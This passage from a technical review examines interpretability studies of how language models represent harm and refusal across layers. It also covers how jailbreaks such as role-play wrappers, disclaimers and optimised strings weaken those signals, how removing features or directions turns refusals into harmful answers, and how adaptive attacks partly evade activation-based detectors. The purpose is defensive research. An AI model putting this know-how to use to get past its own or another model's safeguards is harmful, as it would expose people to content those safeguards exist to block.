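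The weaker effect at the last position may partly come from the scoring. The test requires a complete refusal, but a patch at the last position mainly controls the first word of the reply. For later words, the model can still attend to the prompt, which mentions a cake. Some patches produced "I'm" followed by "happy" instead of "sorry". Scoring only the first word would probably have shown a stronger effect at the last position.

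### A detector for the middle layers

The same team used these results to build SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator), a small neural network that detects harmful prompts from a model's activations. It reads the activations at every token position, from layers 10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. It detects patterns that span three layers and two to five tokens, then keeps the strongest response anywhere in the prompt. The team trained it on about 5,500 prompts after removing those marked as jailbreaks.

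The request's own tokens are worth examining because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an attack string added after the request can't change what the model computes at those tokens. An attack that rewrites the request or puts text before it can.

The team set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Many of these sound harmful, so the rate on ordinary prompts should be lower. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that SALO detected, with a linear probe's result in brackets.

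| Type of prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 99.0 (99.0) | 99.0 (98.7) | 98.3 (93.4) |
| Prefilled reply | 99.4 (96.5) | 99.4 (68.1) | 98.8 (87.3) |
| Optimised string | 88.3 (82.9) | 96.5 (71.0) | 85.4 (64.2) |
| Automatically rewritten prompt | 98.8 (99.2) | 98.8 (32.0) | 100.0 (98.8) |

SALO was much more consistent than the probe, especially on Mistral. Taking the strongest response was essential, since a version that averaged over the prompt detected none of the automatically rewritten attacks on Llama. Patterns across several tokens mattered less. A version that examined each layer and token separately did nearly as well on most attacks, though it fell from 85.4 to 80.0 per cent on optimised strings. These results support the idea that the useful signal is concentrated in a few places, but not that it has to follow a particular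 path through the model.

The team also interprets the results as evidence that a jailbreak suppresses the final refusal but leaves an earlier refusal signal intact. The detection rates for optimised strings can't establish this, because they include failed attacks. Only 11.7 per cent of these strings succeeded against Llama without a defence, and SALO missed 14.6 per cent of them, so it could have missed every successful one. The rewritten prompts are better evidence, because 96.8 per cent succeeded against Mistral and SALO still detected 98.8 per cent. But the team trained SALO to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the signal that persisted may have been one of harm rather than refusal.

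A comparison with a fixed direction at the last token has a similar weakness. On Llama, it detected only 0.4 per cent of the optimised strings, but it also detected only 13 per cent of plain harmful requests, even though the model refused nearly all such requests. Its low detection rate under attack is therefore weak evidence of what the attack changed. On Qwen, detection fell from 50 per cent on plain requests to zero on optimised strings, which is more convincing evidence that the attack weakened the signal at the end of the prompt.

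SALO also held up fairly well against an attack designed to evade it. In a test on 70 prompts, detection fell from 98.6 to 84.3 per cent, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 25.7 to 7 per cent, because many of the altered prompts lost their harmful meaning. Only one prompt both evaded detection and got a harmful answer. The attack ran for only 50 optimisation steps, so a longer attack might do better.

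### Features that switch on when others are removed

Prakash and colleagues looked for the smallest set of sparse-autoencoder features whose removal turns a refusal into an answer. They started with features that resemble the refusal direction in each layer, then discarded those that hardly affected the probability of "I" as the first word. Removing the remaining sets of features made Llama-3.1-8B answer 70 per cent of 861 harmful prompts and Gemma-2-2B answer 33 per cent. Removing equal numbers of random active features almost never worked.

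Many of the features in these sets, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts where removing them seemed to matter. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the success rate fell to 43 per cent in Llama and 12 per cent in Gemma. They infer that removing some active features causes inactive ones to switch on and partly restore the refusal.

The role of the dormant features is less clear. In Llama, 74 per cent of them switched on at system tokens after the removal, nearly always at the marker that opens the text. This marker comes before the request, so its activations can't contain information about what the user asked. The features therefore can't be a second detector of harm in the request, but they could be part of a general tendency to refuse. An experiment in Gemma supports that possibility. When the team strengthened such features at the opening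 marker, the model described meditation as harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to discuss it. In Llama, the same treatment produced only garbled text that repeated "no".

Backup of this kind makes it harder to rule out a layer's role in refusal. Khindkar and Povarova saw almost no effect when they removed features at layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B, but the 33 later layers could have compensated, so layer 9 might still contribute to refusal under normal conditions.

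### When the model reasons before it answers

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a refusal can form over many more passes through the layers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied this in four open models. Three learned to reason by imitating a larger model (distillation). The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning and was also explicitly trained to reason about safety rules.

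For each prompt, the team generated five pieces of reasoning and then five replies from each. They scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the model had already decided before it started reasoning, the choice of reasoning shouldn't affect the score. The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | All replies to a prompt | Replies from the same reasoning |
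|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The scores varied less once the reasoning was fixed, but part of this drop comes from the method. Suppose one reply out of 25 complies by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.20. If the replies are split into groups of five that share the same reasoning, the standard deviation is 0.4 in the group with that reply and zero in the other four, which averages to 0.08. The reasoning would appear to matter even though it had no effect. This could explain much of the drop in the three distilled models, but not the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

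Individual prompts give stronger evidence for the distilled models. On some prompts, one piece of reasoning always led to refusal and another always led to compliance. The team selected 32 prompts like this for two of the models and restarted the reasoning after each sentence. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. The model usually complied when it began by treating the request as its own problem to solve, and usually refused when it began by noting that somebody was asking. For one prompt, two such openings gave average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 replies each. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, which had learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became clear more gradually. Because the team chose prompts where the reasoning strongly affected the outcome, these results don't show how often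 the first sentence decides it in general.

In these cases, the layers that processed the request had not determined whether the model would refuse. The same prompt, with the same activations, could lead to refusal or compliance depending on which tokens the model sampled next. A probe at the end of the prompt could at best estimate the probability of refusal.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also extracted refusal directions, either from the end of the prompt or from the written reasoning. Removing these directions increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered reasoning test scores by 5 to 30 per cent in relative terms, so some refusals may have been lost because the models reasoned worse rather than because they lost a specific refusal mechanism.

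## Does the harm signal fade before the output?

In Qwen2.5-7B, refusing words become readable only at a relative depth of about 0.8. If a jailbreak made the harm signal fade before that point, the late layers would have little left to turn into a refusal. Two studies report a signal that rises through the middle layers and falls towards the end, as this account predicts, but neither is good evidence for it. One study seems to compare jailbreaks with baselines that are already questionable requests, so its score reflects formatting more than harm. The other finds the fall in models without safety training.

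### A peak at layer 66

Hoffend (2025), a student who posted the results on the forum LessWrong, makes the most direct claim that the harm signal falls in late layers. Hoffend tested the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 300 sets of three prompts: a baseline, a variant and a paraphrase of the baseline. In one set, the baseline asks how to make a loud bang for a theatre production, and the variant asks for a device that would shatter windows in a crowded area.

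After each prompt, Hoffend forced a single space as the first token of the reply and recorded the vector at that position after every layer. With $d$ for cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), the score at layer $\ell$ is

$$S_\ell = d\big(h_\ell^{\mathrm{base}}, h_\ell^{\mathrm{variant}}\big) - d\big(h_\ell^{\mathrm{base}}, h_\ell^{\mathrm{paraphrase}}\big).$$

The paraphrase's distance from the baseline is subtracted from the variant's to try to remove the effect of rewording. If the variant's distance is 0.40 and the paraphrase's is 0.05, the score is 0.35.

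For plain harmful requests, the average score rose from about 0.002 at the first layer to about 0.35 near the end. It peaked between layers 75 and 77 and fell only 6 to 13 per cent by the last layer. For the 60 jailbreaks, the average score peaked at layer 66 and then fell 51 per cent.

Hoffend suggests that the model may detect a jailbreak midway and override the detection later, but also lists other explanations. Jailbreaks have unusual formatting, such as role-play and fake system instructions, and their text may be less predictable. The model may also switch from treating the prompt as a harmful request to treating it as an instruction to follow. The post covers one model and one forced token, and includes no interventions. The most important missing control, which Hoffend also identifies, is harmless requests in jailbreak formatting.

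A more basic problem is that the baseline for the post's sample jailbreak is already a question about breaking into a car. The variant puts a wrapper, a fake system instruction, in front of the same question, and the paraphrase asks about getting into a car without keys. The variant adds no new harmful aim, so the score measures the effect of the wrapper. If the other jailbreak sets follow this design, the late fall in the score means that the last layers treat the wrapped question more like the bare one. That could happen because the wrapper is losing its influence, which would be the opposite of an override.

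Cosine distance can also fall when the harm signal hasn't changed. In the earlier three-number example, the distance between the harmful prompt and its harmless twin drops from 0.40 after layer 10 to 0.02 at the end because the part they share has grown. This growth alone doesn't explain why the distance fell so much more for jailbreaks than for plain requests in the same model, and formatting is the more likely reason.

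Only one of the 300 sets met the post's own test for suppression. The test subtracts the average score above layer 50 from the average up to layer 20, and a result above 0.03 counts as suppression. This is compatible with the 51 per cent loss, because the test can't detect a fall that happens entirely within the last 30 layers. Suppose a score climbs steadily from 0 to 0.10 at layer 66 and then halves by the last layer. Its early average is about 0.015 and its late average about 0.08, so the result is roughly −0.07, which the post classifies as "robust". The count is therefore good evidence that the score is rarely strong early and weak late, but it doesn't settle whether the late fall is real.

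### Uncertainty while reading the prompt

Nikolenko and colleagues measured something quite different. As a model reads a prompt, it predicts the next word at every token. The team used the logit lens to read these predictions at eight layers and calculated the entropy of each one,

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v),$$

which is 0 for a certain prediction and grows as the probability spreads over more words. They then tested whether the trend in entropy over the course of a prompt separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

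One measure, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of tokens. It takes the number of pairs where entropy rises from the earlier token to the later one, subtracts the number where it falls, and divides by the total number of pairs. If the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5 and 2, entropy falls in five of the six pairs and rises in one, so τ is −0.67. Another measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction was down for Llama and Qwen but up for Gemma, so whether a harmful request makes a model more or less certain as it processes the prompt depends on the model.

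The table gives the AUROC at six of the eight layers, averaged over six pairings of a harmful and a harmless dataset. Depths are approximate.

| Model | Measure | First layer | 25% | 55% | 69% | 82% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kendall's τ | 0.593 | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.798 | 0.842 | 0.724 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Monotonicity | 0.577 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.865 |
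| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean entropy | 0.595 | 0.768 | 0.604 | 0.663 | 0.738 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3-8B | Kendall's τ | 0.666 | 0.770 | 0.819 | 0.752 | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3-8B | Monotonicity | 0.750 | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.941 | 0.944 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mean entropy | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.737 | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.919 |
| Gemma-7B | Kendall's τ | 0.683 | 0.678 | 0.832 | 0.796 | 0.689 | 0.553 |
| Gemma-7B | Monotonicity | 0.545 | 0.660 | 0.730 | 0.759 | 0.695 | 0.656 |
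| Gemma-7B | Mean entropy | 0.589 | 0.564 | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.570 | 0.638 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated at 50 to 85 per cent of depth and degrades at the final layer. That describes Gemma well, and Llama's τ fairly well. In Qwen the trend measures hardly fall. (For Gemma's last layer, the main text of the paper gives a τ figure of 0.458, which is below chance. Every figure in the appendix, the source of this table, is above 0.5, so the appendix probably scores each measure in whichever direction works better.)

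Whether the signal falls also depends on how it is measured. In Llama and Qwen, a simpler measure, the plain average of the entropies, separates the prompts best at the last layer, with an AUROC above 0.9. This suggests that the signal is still present there.

These results also reveal little about jailbreaks, despite the paper's title. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist mostly of plain requests, and the team did not check whether the models would answer them. In Hoffend's experiment, the harm signal barely faded for plain requests. The two studies therefore support each other less than their similar curves suggest.

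Much of the separation probably comes from superficial differences between the datasets. In Llama, monotonicity reaches an AUROC of 0.931 at layer 4 of 32. The highest entropy in the prompt reaches 0.930 after the first layer, when the model has done hardly any processing. Prompt length could explain this, since a longer prompt has more chances to contain an extreme value. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with length and vocabulary to future work.

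Their own test supports this suspicion. They replaced the ordinary harmless requests with the benign part of JailbreakBench, whose prompts resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. At the 69 per cent layer, the AUROC for monotonicity fell from 0.941 to 0.348 in Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 in Qwen and from 0.759 to 0.436 in Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean the harmless prompts usually scored as more harmful than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues accept that the measure captures how a prompt is composed rather than whether it is harmful. If so, the measure's decline at the last layer isn't evidence that harm recognition declines there.

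The choice of models weakens the case further. The paper's model identifiers show that the Llama and Gemma models are base versions and only the Qwen model is post-trained. By the main text's figures, τ fell least in Qwen, by 0.009 from the 69 per cent layer to the last, compared with 0.080 in Llama and 0.338 in Gemma. Three models from three developers are too few to conclude that safety training prevents the fall, but safety training can't have caused it in the two base models. Those models also had no trained refusal for their late layers to override.

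### Ordinary reasons for a late fall

A harm signal can weaken in the last layers for reasons that apply to any text, such as dilution. Csordás and colleagues measured the growth of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same size and number of layers as Hoffend's model. The residual stream grew rapidly with depth. Each layer's contribution relative to it dropped sharply around the middle of the network, then increased again in the last few layers. If those late additions are unrelated to harm, they reduce the harm signal's share of the residual stream.

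They also compared the direction of each layer's output with the vector it was added to. Layers in the first half, except the earliest, tended to erase existing content, while layers in the second half tended to strengthen it. The measurements come from ten maths word problems, so a jailbreak could still cause late erasure that this average doesn't capture.

The other ordinary reason is that the last layers specialise in choosing the next word. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, none of them safety-trained, and proposed four stages of processing. The model first joins tokens into words and names, then builds features of the text, then converts these into predictions, and finally sharpens them.

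Lad and colleagues' evidence for the last two stages comes from individual MLP neurons. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a few words, and suppression neurons lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85 per cent of depth. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber them and MLP outputs are largest. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may delete features the model no longer needs, but they identified these neurons by their output weights and did not observe the deletion of any particular feature.

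Hoffend's jailbreak score peaked at layer 66 of 80, or 83 per cent of depth, and Nikolenko and colleagues' band ends at 85 per cent. Both falls therefore begin roughly where models without safety training move from building up a prediction to sharpening it. The match is only approximate and involves different models, but it means that neither fall needs an explanation specific to refusal.

The same pattern appears in tasks unrelated to safety. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks, which test how well a model's vectors capture the content of a text. Intermediate layers often beat the final one, by up to 16 per cent. The paper attributes this to the final layer, which can become too specialised in predicting words, the model's pretraining task.

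Most harm measurements use the position just before the first word of the reply, where specialisation may matter most. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token factual answer needs more layers than the tokens after it.

A drop in the harm signal in late layers may also have limited consequences. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of the network at earlier tokens only, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed. Late layers mostly affect the model's next-token prediction at the same position. That prediction matters a great deal at the start of a reply, but losing the harm signal in the late layers at one position doesn't stop the model from using it at the next.

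### Harm signals that last to the end

Several studies that fit a separate measure at each layer found no general fade. The clearest contrast with Hoffend's curves comes from *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, where projections for harmful prompts rise through to the last layer. The paper first scales every vector to length 1, so dilution would have lowered these projections. Jailbreaks typically crossed the detection threshold at about layer 7, and their projection increased on 83 per cent of layer-to-layer steps.

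The paper also compared detectors that used different parts of the network. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, runs from 0 to 100.

| Layers used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Late third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The last third of the layers does about as well as the middle third. In OLMo2, a detector that used only the last layer's projection scored 96.3 on a jailbreak dataset, compared with 98.4 when it used all the trajectory measures, so the last layer still held nearly all the useful information.

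The projection rose on 83 per cent of steps, which leaves about five steps in a 32-layer model where it didn't, and these could include the last few. Detectors built on random directions also scored 77 to 80, so telling the prompts apart hardly requires a harm direction. The result is good evidence that harmful prompts remain distinguishable in late layers, but weaker evidence that harm is what distinguishes them.

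*NeuroBreak* also suggests that the harm signal lasts into later layers, where its probes were most accurate on attack-modified requests. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found similar evidence by looking for the layers where individual features of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models reveal most about whether a prompt is harmful. In Qwen and Gemma, these were late layers for all eight languages tested. In Llama, only the English harm features peaked in the middle, at layer 19 of 32.

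### Controls for a fading signal

Each explanation of a late fall predicts a different result in a suitable control experiment.

| Explanation | Control | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak formatting | Put harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper and compare them | The fall disappears |
| Growth of the vector | Measure the signal's raw size and its share of the vector | The size holds steady and the share falls |
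| Specialisation in the next word | Measure an unrelated property, such as topic, in the same prompts | The unrelated property fades as well |
| Safety-specific override | Compare base and chat versions, and jailbreaks that work with those that fail | The fall is larger in chat models and in jailbreaks that work |

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their chat versions, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base models, and later training did not systematically improve this. The team also calculated how much each attention or MLP update changes the separation:

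$$\delta = \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{after the update}) - \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{before the update}).$$

Attention in the early layers produced most of the gains. The MLP updates changed the separation by almost nothing, or reduced it slightly.

Training did change the refusal. Weng and colleagues measured how much more each MLP raises refusing words over compliant ones when the prompt is harmful. The median share of this effect that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23 per cent in base models to 64 per cent in chat models. The measure reads layers through the output matrix, so it somewhat favours late layers. Still, chat models seem to add a refusal in the late layers without removing much of the harm signal. These comparisons used plain harmful prompts, so they don't rule out a fade that occurs only under attack.

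The same study followed the signal through the written reasoning of six Qwen models. Probe accuracy fell as the models wrote their reasoning, then recovered just before the answer. Low probe accuracy at one position can therefore be temporary.

For jailbreaks, the closest thing to Hoffend's missing control comes from Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both in the same role-play wrapper. Subtracting the average vector of the harmless requests from that of the harmful ones gives a contrast in which most of the wrapper's effect cancels out. With $r$ for the contrast between the plain requests and $\delta$ for the contrast between the wrapped ones, they calculated

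$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong as the plain one along the same direction, and 0 means it has no component along that direction.

They measured this at the tokens of the request and at the template tokens that introduce the reply. In the late layers of three models, when the wrapper turned a refusal into an answer, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the reply begins. The contrast was therefore still strong in the late layers at the request, and the loss was between token positions rather than between layers. This fits the weaker effects at the end of the prompt in the patching experiments of *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*.

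The harm signal may still be present where the reply begins, despite the drop there. Without the wrapper, the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one, so the contrast between them at that position includes the difference between refusing and answering. When the wrapper makes the model answer both, that part of the contrast disappears even if the harm signal is unchanged.

When the model refused despite the jailbreak wrapper, ρ where the reply begins was 0.26 to 0.30, higher than for successful jailbreaks but still far below 1. Most of the weakening therefore occurred whether or not the jailbreak worked, and only a smaller part was specific to successful ones. Anyone studying only successful jailbreaks could easily attribute the whole drop to an override.

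The design has some flaws. In the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts included a short system message that the wrapped ones lacked, but Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with values of 0.80 and 0.11. Chowdhury and colleagues also wrote the harmless counterparts themselves, without independent validation, and later found that one was still harmful and another was malformed.

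They also tested causation by adding the missing part of the contrast back at one layer, at the position where the reply begins. At the best settings, this made the model refuse every previously successful jailbreak in a group. They consider the test exploratory because they computed the added direction from the same requests they tested it on. The direction also includes refusal itself, so the result shows that refusal can be restored at that position, but not that the jailbreaks worked because the harm signal had faded.

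*Bleeding Pathways* (2025) used another version of the formatting control. It put the same disguise on harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, then tested at each layer whether a classifier could separate them at the last token of the prompt. The paper concludes that jailbreaks confuse the model's representations, and reports that harmful and harmless replies become harder to separate as the model writes more harmful text. Both results come from positions after the request, where Chowdhury and colleagues found the contrast weakest, so there could still be a clear harm signal at the request itself.

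## What jailbreaks change from layer to layer

A role-play frame, a string of optimised characters and a request disguised as code can all get the same harmful answer from a model, but they may change different things inside it. Researchers have proposed three accounts. In the first, a jailbreak makes the model represent the request as less harmful, so a refusal never starts. In the second, the model still represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse, as Zhao and colleagues found for some jailbreaks. In the third, the attack suppresses a few specific features that refusal depends on. The third account is more detailed than the other two and could be true alongside either.

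### Requests that look less harmful

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, first studied Vicuna-13B, a 40-layer chat model that is vulnerable to many jailbreaks. They combined 352 harmful requests with 24 types of jailbreak and recorded how each type changed the vector at the last token of the instruction. On a two-dimensional plot of layer 20, the changes clustered by type of attack. Evil personas were grouped together with fictional framing nearby, while rules about writing style were elsewhere. The plot for layer 40 was similar, except that the style attacks were closer together. Prompts that use the same jailbreak also share words, so these clusters would probably appear even if every attack worked the same way. Ball and colleagues caution that attacks with different meanings could still trigger similar pathways.

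They tested this by steering: they averaged the change each type of jailbreak made to the vector, then subtracted that "jailbreak vector" while the model answered successful jailbreaks of various types. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), the peer-reviewed version by the same team (Rimsky now publishes as Panickssery), extends the work to seven models and 26 jailbreak types. In the four models most vulnerable to jailbreaks, subtracting a jailbreak vector at a middle layer cut the success rate from 100 per cent to between 0 and 14 per cent. A random vector of the same length left it at 57 to 71 per cent. In Qwen1.5-14B, the only model where the team varied the layer, steering worked much less well at early and late layers than at middle ones.

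Part of the effect isn't specific to jailbreaks. The 2024 version included a vector made by translating requests into Italian, a change that hardly ever gets past Vicuna's refusals. Subtracting this vector still lowered the average success rate to 38 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a random vector.

To test whether the attacks all reduce perceived harm, the team built a harm direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording. In the middle layer of Vicuna-13B, every type of successful jailbreak aligned less with this direction at the end of the instruction than the plain requests did. Most of the other models showed the same drop, but it was much smaller in MPT-7B.

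How much a jailbreak lowers the harm signal doesn't predict how often it succeeds. Two fictional attacks lowered the signal most but weren't the most successful, and one evil-persona attack on Qwen1.5-14B lowered it comparatively little but worked about 96 per cent of the time. The team therefore removed the harm direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the steering. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that still succeeded.

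| Model | Jailbreak vector | Same vector without the harm direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT-7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |

In every model except MPT-7B, the vectors depend heavily on the harm direction. But subtracting a vector that points away from harm amounts to adding the harm direction, which Ball and colleagues found makes models refuse even harmless questions. The steering could therefore restore refusals even if the jailbreak had never lowered the harm signal.

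The drop is better evidence for the first account, but it was measured at a token position where harm and refusal are hard to separate. When the team averaged over all the instruction's tokens instead, the drop was smaller in every model except MPT-7B, so some of the apparent loss of the harm signal may have been a loss of the refusal signal.

### Harm that the model registers but doesn't act on

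Liu and colleagues make the broadest case for the second account, which they call the "recognition–enforcement gap". Their paper covers seven Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but reports only computing requirements for the largest. In the other six, they trained a probe (a small neural network) at each layer to classify prompts from the last token's vector. In Qwen3-4B, the probe trained on the vectors entering the first layer was nearly useless, the one a layer later separated the classes well, and those in the deeper layers were almost perfect.

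The team then reworded the harmful prompts in 16 ways. Eight added a disclaimer before or after the text, calling it fictional, artistic or otherwise innocent. The rest included role-play, a change of topic, irrelevant pleasant remarks, and changes of tone or grammar. At each layer, they measured the share of reworded prompts that the probe still classified as harmful.

The effect of a disclaimer depended on its position in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, probes in the early layers still caught most prompts that opened with a disclaimer, but detection fell sharply in the deeper layers. A disclaimer at the end mainly disrupted detection in the middle layers. In Qwen3-4B, probes in the early layers detected prompts with a fictional opening well, but those in the final layers largely missed them. No layer was reliable against every rewording, and models of different sizes had similar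 weak points.

Liu and colleagues interpret the loss in deep layers as a sign that the model overrides the harm signal. A simpler explanation is that the probe reads the last token, which is far from a disclaimer at the start. Early layers may mostly reflect the nearby words, which haven't changed, while deeper layers bring in the disclaimer. A disclaimer at the end changes the words where the probe reads. Both patterns could arise without any late component acting against a refusal.

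The paper's second measure is drift, the cosine $C_\ell$ between the vectors of the original and reworded prompts at layer $\ell$. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, small additions hardly moved the vector. Changes of meaning or grammar lowered the cosine to 0.7–0.8 from the earliest layers, and it then stayed level through the middle of the network. For changes of meaning, such as role-play, it fell below 0.6 after layer 25. The paper treats this last drop as confirmation that the decisive override happens late, but the cosine compares whole vectors, and the last layers specialise in predicting the next word, so any two prompts that call for different continuations should separate there. Like Hoffend's scores, this measure lacks a control that puts a harmless request in the same wrapper.

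Averaging the drift over all $L$ layers gives what the paper calls the Attack Consistency Index,

$$\mathrm{ACI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(1 - C_\ell).$$

The team calculated it against the harmful original and against a matched harmless prompt. These are the values for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Rewording | Distance from the harmful original | Distance from the harmless match |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer before the text | 0.09 | 0.22 |
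| Disclaimer after the text | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Change of meaning | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Small additions | 0.09 | 0.23 |

All four kinds of rewording stay closer to the harmful original than to the harmless match, and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar values. That fits the second account. The paper also concludes that the first and last kinds shift prompts towards harmless ones. These numbers can't establish that, because they don't include the original prompt's distance from the harmless match.

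The main evidence for the gap is that semantic rewordings reduced the models' refusals by 41 per cent but the accuracy of the middle-layer probes by only 6 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes also flagged 91.1 per cent of a large set of jailbreak prompts. Liu and colleagues state that the probes show only that the classes are separable, not that the model uses the information when it writes.

The examples used to train the probes are a more serious problem. The harmful ones were 1,000 captions derived from explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 short descriptions of happy home life. The two sets had a similar structure, but a probe could separate them by detecting sexual content or by flagging anything that doesn't resemble happy home life, neither of which has much to do with recognising a request for help with a crime.

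Results from the team's detector, Sentinel, suggest that this happened. Sentinel combines the vectors from five to eight layers. The team ranked layers by probe accuracy and skipped any that responded to the rewordings in nearly the same way as one already chosen. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gave layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. On three sets of explicit or otherwise unsafe prompts, Sentinel caught 76 to 99 per cent and raised no false alarms.

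A fourth set mixes toxic and neutral text, and Sentinel's accuracy on it was about 84 per cent for all six models. The published precision and recall imply that about 84 per cent of the texts were toxic, so labelling everything toxic would have scored about the same. They also imply that Sentinel flagged 91 to almost 100 per cent of the neutral texts. Its 91.1 per cent detection rate on jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the model represented them as harmful. Its lead on the jailbreak set, with 91 per cent accuracy against 67 to 72 per cent for three other detectors, is weak evidence for the same reason.

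Combining layers made the detector harder to fool. An optimisation program given complete information about the detector fooled a single-layer version every time, after an average of 13 steps. Against the full version, its success rate rose from 17 per cent to at most 58 per cent. The program only had to get the prompt past the detector. A complete attack would be harder because it would also have to obtain a harmful answer. These results are decent evidence that different layers carry partly different information, though they don't show what that information is.

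### Features that other features hold down

In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) look for the parts of a refusal that a jailbreak switches off. They use transcoders, which approximate an MLP as a sum of thousands of features. Each feature $f$ has an encoder vector $e_f$, the pattern it responds to, and a decoder vector $d_f$, the content it writes to the residual stream. About 99 per cent of features are inactive on any given prompt. Some match nothing in the prompt. Others match something, but active features elsewhere write content that opposes their encoder vectors and keeps them below their threshold.

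An active feature $s$ suppresses $f$ if its output points against the pattern $f$ responds to, so that the weight $w_{s \to f} = d_s \cdot e_f$ is negative. For a prompt $P$, the paper defines the drive on a feature and the suppression acting on it as

$$\alpha_f(P) = e_f \cdot \bar{r}(P), \qquad \gamma_f(P) = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\,\bar{a}_s(P),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average residual vector over the prompt, $\bar{a}_s$ is the suppressor's average activation, and the sum covers the active suppressors. Suppose two suppressors have weights of −0.5 and −0.2 and activations of 4 and 5. The suppression is 2 + 1 = 3. If a jailbreak raises the first activation to 16, it becomes 8 + 1 = 9, three times as strong.

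The third ingredient is safety criticality, SC, the share of refused prompts that the model answers once the feature is set to zero. The three together make the Counterfactual Activation Potential,

$$\mathrm{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f)\cdot z_\gamma(f)\cdot \mathrm{SC}(f),$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\gamma$ are the drive and suppression, averaged over refused prompts and expressed in standard deviations from the mean of the features under comparison. Swain and Dutta intend the score to be high only when all three parts are high. A product of two standardised values doesn't guarantee this. A feature one standard deviation below average on both drive and suppression gets the same score as one that is equally far above average on both.

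To find candidates, the team ran about 86,000 prompts through each of five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and kept the 50 features per model that most consistently responded more to refused prompts than to harmless ones. For 78 to 100 per cent of candidates, setting that feature alone to zero turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. One flip is a weak test, but the most effective single feature flipped between 54 per cent of refusals in Qwen3-8B and 82.5 per cent in Gemma-3-4B. A separate search on HarmBench prompts recovered many of the same features in the three models tested.

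Most of these features are in the last fifth of the network. In Qwen3-8B, all of them come from the last seven layers, half from the final one. A change this late might only stop the model from writing words of refusal, a risk that Arditi and colleagues avoided. Gemma-2-2B is the exception, with features from layer 9 of 26 onwards.

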